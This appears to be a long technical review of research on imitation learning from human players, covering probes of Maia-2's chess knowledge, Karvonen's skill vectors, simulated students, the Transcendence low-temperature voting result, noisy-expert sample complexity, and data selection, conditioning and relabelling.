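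They did not count the clone's smaller habits. Before it was trained on the strong player, it sometimes shot at the chickens that wander around the map, apparently a habit it learned from bored players. It also paused in the middle of turns, as people do when they reach the edge of the mouse pad and have to lift the mouse. The clone has no mouse pad, so it didn't need to pause.

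## Does a model that plays badly know the better move?

Maia-2, which predicts the moves of players at a given rating, may choose a blunder at a rating below 1100 and the best move in the same position at a rating above 2000. One possible explanation is that at the low rating the network no longer represents, for example, that its queen is under attack, much as a real beginner often doesn't notice the attack. Another is that the network still represents the attack but gives it too little influence on the move, like an expert pretending to be a beginner who notices the attack and leaves the queen there anyway.

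Researchers test what a model knows by checking whether they can read a fact about the position from the network's internal numbers, and whether that fact can lead to a better move. If a copied mistake comes from unused knowledge, a small change to the model might remove it, but missing knowledge would require further training.

### Reading chess concepts from Maia-2

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested both explanations. They ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 of its rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, always giving both players the same rating. They kept the 2.28 million positions in which the model switched from a worse move to the best one as the rating rose and never switched back. The test set was the 1,147,280 of these positions in which the model's move at the lowest setting was a blunder.

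Maia-2's encoder first turns the board into a set of features, without access to the rating. Two attention blocks then combine these features in a way that depends on the rating. Finally, an output layer converts the result, a list of 1,024 numbers, into a score for every move. The encoder and output layer are the same at every rating, so any loss of knowledge at low ratings has to happen in the two attention blocks.

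To look for such a loss, Jiao and colleagues defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Most concern a single square, for example whether the opponent has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, danger to the king and files without pawns. In 93.6% of the test positions, the high-rating move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rating move did not.

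They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. A probe answers yes if

w · z + b > 0

where z is the list of internal numbers, and w and b are weights and a constant that the probe learns from labelled examples. A probe can do little calculation of its own, so if it detects a fork reliably, the network must already have made that information easy to read. Each combination of concept, rating setting and attention block had its own probe. The examples contained equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50%.

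The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the rating settings was only about 0.6 percentage points. Probes also worked at ratings they had not been trained on. Those trained at the highest setting scored about 93% at the lowest, so the network stores the concepts in much the same form at every rating.

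This is good evidence that Maia-2 still represents these concepts when it imitates weak players. But the result is partly due to the model's design. Each attention block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so information the encoder has already extracted can easily survive.

Knowledge that isn't directly visible on the board may depend more on the rating the model is given. In their 2024 paper on Maia-2, Tang and colleagues trained probes to recover Stockfish's evaluation of middlegame positions. After the attention blocks, these probes did better at high ratings than at low ones. Probes for two simpler facts, whether the player has both bishops and can capture the queen, did equally well at every rating. A low rating therefore seems to weaken the model's judgement of who is winning, but not its information about which pieces are under attack.

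### Recovering the better move

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network can use it to choose a move. Jiao and colleagues therefore tried to get better moves out of Maia-2 at low ratings. They first retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the model's parameters, using a separate copy for each of 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. Each position contained the concept, the best move dealt with it, and Maia-2's move at the lowest rating was a blunder that ignored it. The layer learned to choose the best move at all 11 rating settings.

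Jiao and colleagues also tried changing the internal numbers directly, a technique called feature steering. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the internal numbers into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given position, and then converts the list back. Because few features are active at once, each is more likely to correspond to something recognisable. They found the features that best indicated each concept and multiplied up to 20 of them by a factor of 2 to 20. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

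The table gives the percentage of new positions in which each version chose the best move:

| Rating setting | Maia-2 unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
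| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The first row combines two rating settings. The researchers chose positions where unchanged Maia-2 always fails at the lower setting, so its 14.4% comes entirely from the higher one, 1100–1199.

Retraining the output layer nearly closed the gap between low and high ratings. At the ratings where Maia-2 had originally gone wrong, the share of moves that were blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0%. Amplifying the concept features reduced it to 32.1% without retraining any part of Maia-2. This amplification changed the probes' average accuracy by at most one percentage point, so it improved the moves without making the concepts much easier for the probes to detect.

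Jiao and colleagues trained another set of layers using only the model's internal states at the highest rating, to test whether the retrained layer had succeeded only because it was trained on the low-rating states. These layers still chose the best move in 80.0% of positions in the lowest band. So a way of choosing moves learned from Maia-2's imitation of strong players also works on the internal states it produces when imitating weak ones.

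### Why the retrained layers transfer poorly

Jiao and colleagues tested each retrained output layer on positions for concepts it wasn't trained on. In every band except the lowest, the layers did worse on these positions than unchanged Maia-2. If retraining had made the layers better at chess in general, it should have helped here too, so Jiao and colleagues conclude that each layer recovered the use of one particular concept.

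The poor transfer could also mean that the layers learned narrow habits during retraining. For example, in all the training positions for the layer on weakly defended enemy pieces on e5, the best move dealt with that piece, usually by capturing it. The layer could do well by learning to favour captures on e5, which would often be wrong in other positions. Some of the rise to 82.8% may therefore come from such a habit. Testing each layer on positions that contain its concept, but where the best move doesn't deal with it, would help check this.

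Feature steering is less open to this objection because it doesn't teach the model which moves to play. But in both experiments the researchers in effect selected the relevant concept for the model. A typical position contains many threats and possible captures, and much of a strong player's skill lies in seeing which ones matter. The experiments show that Maia-2 at a low rating keeps the information needed for a better move, but not that it identifies that move and then selects a different one.

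The choice of positions also limits the result. Tang and colleagues found that only about 22% of ordinary positions show a single switch from a worse move to the best one. Maia-2 finds the best move in every position tested at some rating, so the model had to contain the necessary knowledge. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about mistakes that Maia-2 makes at every rating, such as those that even its strongest demonstrators share. For the mistakes they cover, giving Maia-2 a high rating is a simpler way to get the better move.

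Jiao and colleagues also acknowledge that their concepts describe the current board, not plans several moves long, and that they studied only one small model. The success of the retrained output layer doesn't show where in the network the weak play originates, because the rating acts earlier than that layer. They don't claim that unused knowledge is the only reason for Maia-2's weaker play, or that language models work the same way.

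### A model that estimates the players' strength

Maia-2 receives the players' ratings, but many clones receive only the moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, showed that such a model can estimate the players' strength from the moves. He trained two small language models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. The models started with no knowledge of chess and received no ratings.

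Karvonen then trained linear probes to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The best probe on the larger model was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on a network of the same size with random weights, so the model had learned something about skill during training. This makes sense because estimating a player's skill helps a model predict the next move.

To find out whether the estimate affected the model's play, Karvonen averaged its internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players. He subtracted one average from the other to get a "skill vector", a list of 512 numbers. During play, he added this vector to the model's internal numbers or subtracted it from them, multiplied by a small factor. The opponent was Stockfish at its weakest level, rated about 1300. In half of the tests, the game began with 20 random moves. The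 results below count a draw as half a win:

| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger model, 20 random moves first | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, 20 random moves first | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The falls in the last column are weak evidence by themselves, because almost any interference with a network can make it play worse. Karvonen made sure over 98% of the model's moves were still legal, but a model can suffer subtler damage and still make legal moves. The improvements are more convincing, because adding the vector gave the model no new knowledge of chess, yet the larger model's score after a random opening rose 2.6-fold.

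Karvonen suggests that a random opening resembles a game between weak players, so the model continues it with weak moves. His probe supports this. It classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. Adding the skill vector recovered about half of the score the larger model lost after a random opening. The model may have lost the other half because the positions were unfamiliar or already bad.

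This suggests another way for a clone's mistakes to build up. After a blunder, the clone may estimate that the player is weak and choose worse moves, even in a position it could handle well. However, twenty random moves are an extreme case, and Karvonen didn't test a single blunder.

### Language models that imitate weaker people

Researchers have also tested whether language models can imitate people who know less than they do, mostly because teachers and software developers would like to practise on simulated pupils. Maia-2 learned weak play from large numbers of weak players' games, whereas a simulated pupil is usually a capable model told to seem less capable. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the "competence paradox" in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*.

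A general instruction to answer like a child has little effect. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave six models a reading test that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken. They asked the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would and mentioned that the pupil might not always be right. The pupils in the main comparison group answered 69% of questions correctly, while the models scored between 96% and 99%. Within the GPT and Gemini families, the more capable model imitated pupils less realistically. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) similarly found that models that struggled with mathematics questions were better at simulating how real students would do on them.

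Balog and Bakken got more realistic results by having their simulator record a limited number of facts from the text and answer from those alone. Its wrong answers can therefore come from missing information, as a real pupil's often do.

Models reproduce a mistake much better when the instruction specifies it. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) described one misconception at a time to 13 models and asked them what a short program would do. Claude Opus 5 answered all 60 questions correctly when asked normally, and gave the answer that fitted the misconception 96.7% of the time when told to hold it. Qwen3-coder, a programming model, gave the fitting answer only 45% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the general version of the same size. Qwen3-coder's written reasoning started from the misconception and then switched to solving the problem correctly.

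A simulated misconception may not last through a conversation, though. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave models a pupil's wrong answer to a mathematics problem and asked them to respond to a teacher's comment as that pupil. On arithmetic problems, the largest model switched to the right answer 96% of the time when the comment addressed the pupil's misconception, 94% when it addressed a different one and 93% when it only said that the answer was wrong. A pupil with a real misconception should have needed the relevant explanation much more often. The models had apparently solved the problem themselves.

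This failure may be partly because the models had to infer the misconception from the wrong answer. But when Do and colleagues had them explain the pupil's reasoning first, several described the misconception convincingly and then dropped it as soon as the teacher commented. Training on examples of more selective pupils helped considerably. For one small model, it widened the gap between its response to the relevant comment and its average response to the other two by up to about 55 percentage points.

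Training on real people's work also helps, but the imitation can still be too competent. *SWIM* (2026) compared ways of imitating student essays. A model that only followed instructions imitated weak writers mainly by adding spelling and capitalisation errors to overly simple sentences. A model trained on real essays produced more realistic sentence structure, but its rate of grammatical errors was 84% below that of real weak writers, compared with only 5% below for strong writers.

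All these tests measure what the models write. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), a study of historical role-play, is the closest parallel to *Playing Dumb*. It uses linear probes to measure whether a model internally represents a statement as true, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The statements include claims that people once believed but are now known to be false, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether.

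Sturgeon and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 answers in the voice of each historical character. It played the characters convincingly, but the scores for their false beliefs rose by only 0.05, and it defended those beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough method trained the model on a character's worldview and on descriptions of the model as that character. This raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time.

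Light training therefore changed what the model wrote much more than what the probes detected, as with Maia-2 at a low rating. Deeper training began to change what the probes detected too. The comparison depends on the probes measuring truth, but Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probes may partly measure how plausible or coherent a statement sounds.

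## Can a model outplay everyone it learned from?

Karvonen's chess model played better when he added a skill vector to its internal numbers. A simpler change, lowering the sampling temperature, can make a clone play better than every player in its data. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that their networks also played above the rating ranges they had learned from when put on Lichess. They compared playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

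The Maia network that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently reached about 1500, according to Zhang and colleagues, who took this as the starting point for their own study. Zhang and colleagues presented the resulting paper, *Transcendence*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. They define transcendence as the case in which a model trained only to imitate scores higher than every demonstrator in its data:

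R(model) > max_i R(f_i)

Here f_i is demonstrator i, and R is the average reward over a set of test situations. In chess, the reward for a move could be the player's chance of winning after making it.

### Why an exact copy cannot do it

With unlimited data, the best-fitting network learns the average of its demonstrators' action probabilities. Sampling from that average at temperature 1 is equivalent to picking a demonstrator at random for each decision and acting as that person would. If three players average 50, 60 and 70 points on the test situations, the model averages 60.

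The proof rests on the fact that expected reward is linear in the probabilities. Doubling the probability of a move doubles what that move contributes to the expected reward, so averaging the players' probabilities also averages their rewards:

R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i)

An average can't exceed the largest number that went into it. A bigger network or more games would not help, because the proof already assumes a perfect fit. The same limit applies to whole games, because a perfect clone would produce the same mix of games as the recordings and so get the demonstrators' average result against the same opponents.

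Numerical answers, unlike chess moves, can be averaged directly. If two people guess that a 1,000 kg object weighs 900 kg and 1,100 kg, a model that gives the average guess beats both. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, puts this kind of noise reduction first among five ways an imitator could outperform people. The *Counter-Strike* clone that headed between two paths shows what can happen when training makes a model average choices that have no meaningful average.

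### How a low temperature takes a vote

Low-temperature sampling breaks the limit because it no longer plays the average. Suppose 60% of players choose a good move and 40% choose a bad one. A temperature of 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power (1/τ) before rescaling, so the good move's new probability is

0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) = 0.1296 / 0.1552 ≈ 84%

If the other 40% of players had split evenly among four bad moves, the good move's probability would have risen to 99.7%. A move wins this vote if it has more support than any other move, even without a majority.

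The formula takes no account of which move is good. If 60% of players choose the blunder, its probability also rises to 84%, and the good move's falls to 16%. What a low temperature does for a player's overall results therefore depends on how often most people choose well:

| Positions | Good moves at τ = 1 | At τ = 0.25 | Near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of players choose well | 60% | 84% | 100% |
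| 60% of players blunder | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| A mix with four of the first kind for each of the second | 56% | 70% | 80% |

If the two kinds of position were equally common, the model would choose well half the time at every temperature.

Zhang and colleagues explain the mechanism with a story about Ben, who has never played chess but faces a player rated 1400 in an auditorium full of players rated 1000. Before each of Ben's turns, everyone in the audience shouts a move. They each blunder now and then, but rarely at the same time as most of the others. If Ben always plays the loudest suggestion, he avoids their scattered blunders and plays better than any of them.

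A vote can succeed even when every voter is usually wrong. Suppose one player chooses the right move 40% of the time and otherwise moves the rook, while another chooses the right move 40% of the time and otherwise moves the queen. A low-temperature clone of either player alone would always choose the wrong move. A clone of both gives the right move a probability of 40%, the rook move 30% and the queen move 30%, so near temperature zero it always chooses the right move. Zhang and colleagues use an example with the same structure. This is the reverse of the brake-checking case, in which modelling drivers one at a time preserved a habit that a single model of all of them would have lost.

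### Three chess models and their rating caps

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three language models, called ChessFormers, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. The first trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board or the rules.

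Each model then played 100 games against each of three Stockfish levels. The researchers had already worked out those levels' Lichess ratings from several hundred games against Maia bots. A ChessFormer could output any text as a move, but it lost the game if five attempts in a row were illegal.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper also gives a figure of about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. Even at 1450, ChessFormer 1000 should score about 93% of the points against a player at its cap of 1000. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its cap at any temperature.

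Some of the advantage over people could come from the clock. On Lichess, 24.5% of blitz games end because a player runs out of time, according to *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a chess model that follows written descriptions of a playing style. Those losses lower people's ratings, whereas a small network can move almost instantly. But the clock can't explain why the same ChessFormer passed its cap only at low temperatures.

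A low temperature also suppresses errors that came from the network rather than the players, such as illegal moves, and this probably explains part of the rise in rating. It can't explain all of it, because removing only the network's own errors would raise the model to its demonstrators' average, not past the best of them.

To find out where the gains came from, the researchers took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish's level 1. For each of its moves, they drew 100 alternative moves from the same model at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each one. They also checked how often the model chose one of the moves that Stockfish ranked highest:

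| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's best move | One of its top three | One of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The gain averaged about two percentage points per move but was very uneven. Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions, and in a few it improved the chance of winning by more than five points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake at a decisive moment. A vote changes little when most of the candidate moves are about equally good, but it helps a great deal when it overrules scattered blunders that would lose the game. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and only one rook move avoids heavy losses. As the temperature falls,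 the model becomes more likely to choose that move.

Even near temperature zero, ChessFormer 1000 missed Stockfish's best move about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say their results show only the removal of errors. They found no evidence that a low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning or to solutions a human expert could not have devised. The name "transcendence" overstates an effect that statisticians would recognise as the wisdom of crowds, and the researchers themselves connect it to older work on combining the votes of several models.

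Researchers also looked for the same effect outside chess. On a reading-comprehension test, language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters answered more accurately at low temperatures. This supports the claim that a low temperature removes errors, but it doesn't show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text, because those people never took the test. In a simulation, five artificial labellers each used a distorted version of the correct rule to sort examples into ten classes. A model trained on their labels was more accurate than the best labeller when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

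### Why one model did not pass its cap

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 fell short because its demonstrators' mistakes were too similar. On their account, adding random slips to 1500-rated play gives roughly 1000-rated play, but adding them to 2000-rated play does not give 1500-rated play. Stronger players have already eliminated many careless slips, and they more often trail still better players because they all lack the same knowledge.

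They tested this by measuring how varied the players' choices were in each dataset. The measure is normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂ n

where p(y) is the share of players who chose move y and n is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. With 30 legal moves and a 60–40 split between two of them, it is about 0.2. The average was highest in the dataset capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500, as the explanation predicts.

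This is only indirect support. The calculation needs positions that many players have faced, so the researchers used positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per dataset. Almost all of these come from the opening, the endgame or the very start of the middlegame. Most middlegame positions occur only once, so the measure misses many of the places where players blunder. Entropy also doesn't distinguish scattered mistakes from a choice between equally good moves, and a vote can correct only the mistakes. Three datasets are too few to separate the effect of diversity from that of anything else that changes with the players' strength.

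All three models finished close to 1500, possibly because a network of this size cannot play much better without seeing the board. The larger of Karvonen's models was the same size and also read games as text, but it learned from much stronger players too. Its score against Stockfish's weakest level corresponds to a rating of roughly 1440, although the two studies may not share a scale. If 1500 was the network's limit, ChessFormer 1500 could not have passed its cap no matter how varied its demonstrators were. Training larger networks on the same three datasets would help show whether network size was the limit.

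Anderson and colleagues said that every Maia network played above the rating range of the players it was trained on, even the networks trained on players rated well over 1500, but they gave no ratings to support this. If that is right, voting still helps networks trained on stronger players, at least when the network is given the board position. Anderson and colleagues also said that Maia still made many human-like blunders. When a player made a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia's top choice was that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. In one position, the networks predicted that players choose a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500, so voting picks the wrong move below that level.

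Later chess papers tend to cite the transcendence result without repeating the experiment. Badanin, for example, trained a 210-million-parameter model on games in which both players were rated at least 1800, and it reached a rating of 1837 by always playing its most probable legal move. This doesn't show whether the model outplayed its demonstrators, because the data had a minimum rating instead of a maximum, and the 1837 is on Stockfish's scale, not Lichess's.

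### How many games a clean copy needs

The proofs in *Transcendence* assume unlimited data. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, asked how much data a learner needs when its expert makes mistakes. In their model, the expert follows a good policy π* most of the time, but with probability η picks an action from some other distribution ν:

π_η = (1 − η) π* + η ν

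The learner sees only recordings of this noisy expert and wants to perform as well as π*. In the worst case, the number of recordings it needs grows in proportion to

(1 − η)^−(H+2)

where H is the number of steps. For a game of 40 moves with a 10% error rate, this factor is about 80. With a 30% error rate, it is about 3 million. The result holds even if the learner knows exactly how often the expert errs and what the errors look like. The growth sets in once the expert makes roughly one mistake per game.

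The difficulty resembles compounding error. A player who makes a mistake on 30% of moves gets through 40 moves without one about once in 1.6 million games. A clone that has learned to avoid those mistakes will reach positions its demonstrators hardly ever reached, where it has few human moves to combine.

ChessFormer's success doesn't contradict this. The model only had to beat weak players, not match a flawless one. The theorem also describes tasks in which nothing learned in one situation helps in another, whereas chess positions are similar enough for a network to apply some of what it learns in one to others. The theorem still suggests that results will fall further below the ideal vote as games get longer and demonstrators get worse.

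Sriraman and colleagues prove that the data needed grows at most with the square of the number of steps, rather than exponentially, if the learner can ask the noisy expert what to do in the situations the learner itself reaches, as in DAgger. They tested this on adding 31 numbers and giving the remainder after division by 7. The expert was a program that made errors 20% of the time and could be queried any number of times. Their interactive method clearly outperformed behaviour cloning.

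### When some demonstrators know more than others

*Transcendence* assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to act in every situation. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption and described three ways for a model to outperform its sources. Skill denoising is their name for the voting effect. Skill selection means following whichever demonstrators know most about the situation at hand, and skill generalisation means combining knowledge that no single demonstrator has.

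They tested all three with simulated experts that wrote short factual sentences. The facts came from a network of linked entities structured like Wikidata, a public database, but with invented names, so they could not have appeared in the language models' earlier training data. Each expert had a mix of true and false facts. In the false ones, another entity of the same type replaced the correct one, such as the wrong country for someone's birthplace.

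In the denoising setting, each expert knew a random subset of the facts, equal in size for all experts, and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most probable answer got over 80% right. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20%, as expected from the linearity argument.

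Voting fails if the 80 experts all believe the same falsehood, but selection can help. Suppose nine players in ten misplay a certain endgame in the same way, but the tenth is a specialist who reaches it 20 times as often as each of the others. The specialist then supplies 20 of every 29 recorded examples, or 69%, and a model sampled at a low temperature plays the right move. Selection can remove an error that most players share if most of the data comes from the minority who don't share it.

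It can also work without a low temperature. Say that player A chooses well in 90% of endgames and 50% of openings, and player B does the reverse. In a test made up equally of both, each scores 70%. If A supplies 80% of the endgame data and B supplies 80% of the opening data, an exact clone scores

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact clone can outperform both only if

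E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

Here r is each demonstrator's expected reward in a situation, g is the share of the data there that comes from that demonstrator, and E is the average over the test situations. The condition requires that the better demonstrator in a situation also tends to appear there more often. In the example, the average is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since one demonstrator may be so much better overall that any mixture lowers the score.

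This is consistent with the earlier limit on whole games, because players partly choose which positions they reach. Someone who knows the Sicilian Defence well can play it in most games as Black, so their results already benefit from that choice. Selection at temperature 1 helps when someone else chooses the situations, as when a user asks a language model about law and then about cryptography.

In the selection experiment, each expert was more accurate in some areas than in others and wrote a fact with probability

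αs + (1 − α)

where s is the expert's accuracy in that area. At α = 1, experts never wrote about areas in which they knew nothing. At α = 0.8, they included such facts 20% of the time. With enough experts, models reached almost perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall, and accuracy rose with α. The models always gave their most probable answer, so voting probably contributed too. The experiment also tried only values of α from 0.8 upwards, and many people are less restrained about subjects they don't understand.

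Cunningham points out that selection backfires on topics where the people who say the most know the least. He gives conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as possible examples, and notes that a model answering questions about water like a hydrologist will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. Game recordings carry a similar risk if the players who use a tactic most are those who haven't discovered its flaws.

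A model can use labels, as well as the situation, to tell who is acting. Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data*, trained models on simulated routes across a 20-by-20 grid where some squares carried a penalty. Experts avoided those squares, while novices ignored the penalty until an expert stepped in to correct them. Without labels, the models produced the best route about as often as pure expert routes appeared in the data. When the data marked the novice and expert parts, and the researchers asked for an expert's route, the models produced the best one about 30% of the time, even though only 0.5% of the training routes were purely expert.

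Models trained with labels on every route failed completely if the request left out the expert label, but labelling only some of the routes fixed this. Because the simulated experts were already perfect, the models could approach the best demonstrator but not surpass it.

### Answers that no demonstrator could give

In skill generalisation, the model faces situations that no demonstrator could handle alone. Abreu and colleagues used questions that require two facts in a row, such as the capital of the country where a person was born. One simulated expert could supply the person's birthplace and another could supply the capital, but none could supply both. These experts made no errors for voting to correct.

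The model, a version of Llama with a billion parameters, learned the single facts almost perfectly. It also trained on up to 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both steps, so that it could learn how to chain facts together. The researchers then tested it on chains that crossed from one expert's knowledge to another's:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
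| Training with all 80,000 two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with the single facts reworded in several ways | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate fact before answering | over 60% |

Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added two-step examples. Rewording the single facts helped a little, but rewording the two-step examples had no effect. The model therefore combined knowledge from different experts, but far less reliably than it recalled each piece. Writing out the intermediate fact helped most, but Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that this turns generalisation into selection. Once the model has named the country, it only needs to recall a capital that some expert knew.

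A chess equivalent would be a model that learns a sacrifice from one group of players and how to win the resulting endgame from another, and so wins from positions where neither group could. Zhang and colleagues did not test for this. A higher rating alone would not show it, because making fewer blunders also raises a rating. A researcher would need to test the model on positions whose solution combines two ideas that never appear together in any one player's games.

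Cunningham distinguishes two standards. A model can have a lower average error than the best person, or it can do better on every question than whoever answers that question best. Voting and selection can meet the first standard. To meet the second, he argues, a model has to combine people's answers into something none of them knew, start from better assumptions about the world, or draw on knowledge that people use but can't state. Abreu and colleagues allow that skill discovery is another possibility, though their framework doesn't cover it.

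## How well do selecting, relabelling and ranking the data remove flaws?

A low sampling temperature cannot remove errors that most players share. To do that, researchers need information from outside the recorded actions, such as a player's rank, the score of a game, an engine's evaluation or a person's view of which of two runs was better. They have used it in four main ways:

| Method | What changes in training | Judgement needed from outside |
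|---|---|---|
| Selection | Only some recordings stay in the data | Which players or runs are good enough |
| Conditioning | The model trains on everything, with a rating or score attached | A rating or score for each recording |
| Relabelling | The situations stay, but a better source supplies the actions | The right action, or the value of each action, in every situation |
| Ranking | A reward model learns from ordered recordings, and reinforcement learning then trains the player | Which of two recordings is better |

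### Keeping only the best play

The Chinese games company Tencent relied on selection for JueWu-SL, which plays *Honor of Kings*, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games*, trained a separate network for each hero by behaviour cloning. They started with games by the top 1% of players and then dropped the games in which those players had done badly. A game stayed in only if the player's score in it beat 90% of players using the same hero. After further thinning, about one frame in twenty remained, which still gave 100 million examples per hero. (DeepMind also filtered AlphaStar's replays by skill.)

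Selecting players by rank and score removed only some of the flaws. Even these players often moved in random or useless directions. To smooth out this jitter, the team replaced each recorded direction with the direction to where the player stood a third of a second later in combat, or a full second later outside it.

The team also found that a network trained on the raw data would learn to attack the wrong heroes. Good players normally attack a fragile hero with strong attacks before a sturdy one with weak attacks, but the sturdy hero takes longer to kill and so is the target in more frames. This bias comes from counting frames, not from bad play. The team corrected it by taking the same number of examples from every attack, however long it lasted. They also balanced the kinds of scene in the data, such as fighting, travelling and collecting resources. A version without this balancing won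 only 17 of 100 games against the full system.

In November 2018, JueWu-SL played ten matches against a team of top-ranked players from Sichuan province and won eight. Both losses came on the same day, when the human team opened by invading the system's "jungle", an area where heroes gain gold and experience by killing monsters. The engineers then split the jungle into a home part and an enemy part and trained the networks further on recorded fights in the home jungle. The system won the remaining four matches. The original recordings had contained an adequate response to the invasion, but the networks had not learned it from the original mix of data.

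Ye and colleagues say that JueWu-SL outplays the top 1% of players, whose games it learned from. Selection may be part of the reason, since a network that copies people's best games copies play above their usual standard. But combining many players' games can also cancel out individual mistakes, and the system may benefit from reacting in 188 milliseconds, which would be quick for a person. The team tested versions without particular inputs and sampling methods but never one trained on unselected players, so we don't know how much selection contributed.

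Filtering by results can also make a flaw more common. Suppose 40% of players take a poisoned pawn, and their opponents are so weak that the players who take it win 70% of their games, compared with 50% for those who leave it alone. If a researcher keeps only the winners' games, the share who take the pawn rises from 40% to 48%. A clone trained on those games makes the mistake more often, which will hurt its results against a stronger opponent.

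Researchers can also select recordings by what the players were trying to do. The Minecraft model trained on 70,000 hours of web video made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44, according to *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. The model did not progress beyond crafting tables, which are needed for most of the game's other technology. Many people in the videos would have been busy with other things, so incompetence probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

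The team then tuned the model on two narrower sets of recordings. In one, contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house. The other contained videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1". The model had already trained on these videos, so tuning on them gave them more weight without adding new footage. With this kind of tuning, the model went on to make stone tools, which takes a proficient player a median of 2.3 minutes.

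### Asking for good play

Selecting only strong players' games discards everything a model could learn from weaker players. Skill conditioning, as in Maia-2, keeps those games and lets the user ask for good play by entering a high rating. However, the model still learns the bad play and will produce it if a user enters a low rating.

A score can serve as the label instead of a rating. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a network to predict each action from the earlier situations and actions and from the points still to come in that recording:

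R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

where r_t is the reward at time t and T is the last step. To play, a user enters the total they want, and the program subtracts points as the model earns them. On Atari games and several other tasks, this did as well as or better than leading methods of offline reinforcement learning, which learn from recordings and their rewards without playing.

If the user asks for more points than any demonstrator scored, the network may extrapolate sensibly or play badly. That label never appeared in the training data, so training has not determined what the network should do. For example, a game might have two halves, each worth 5 points if played well and nothing if played badly. Half the players do well only in the first half and the others only in the second, so every run totals 5. Good and bad openings then carry the same label, so the network has no way to tell them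 apart when asked for 10 points.

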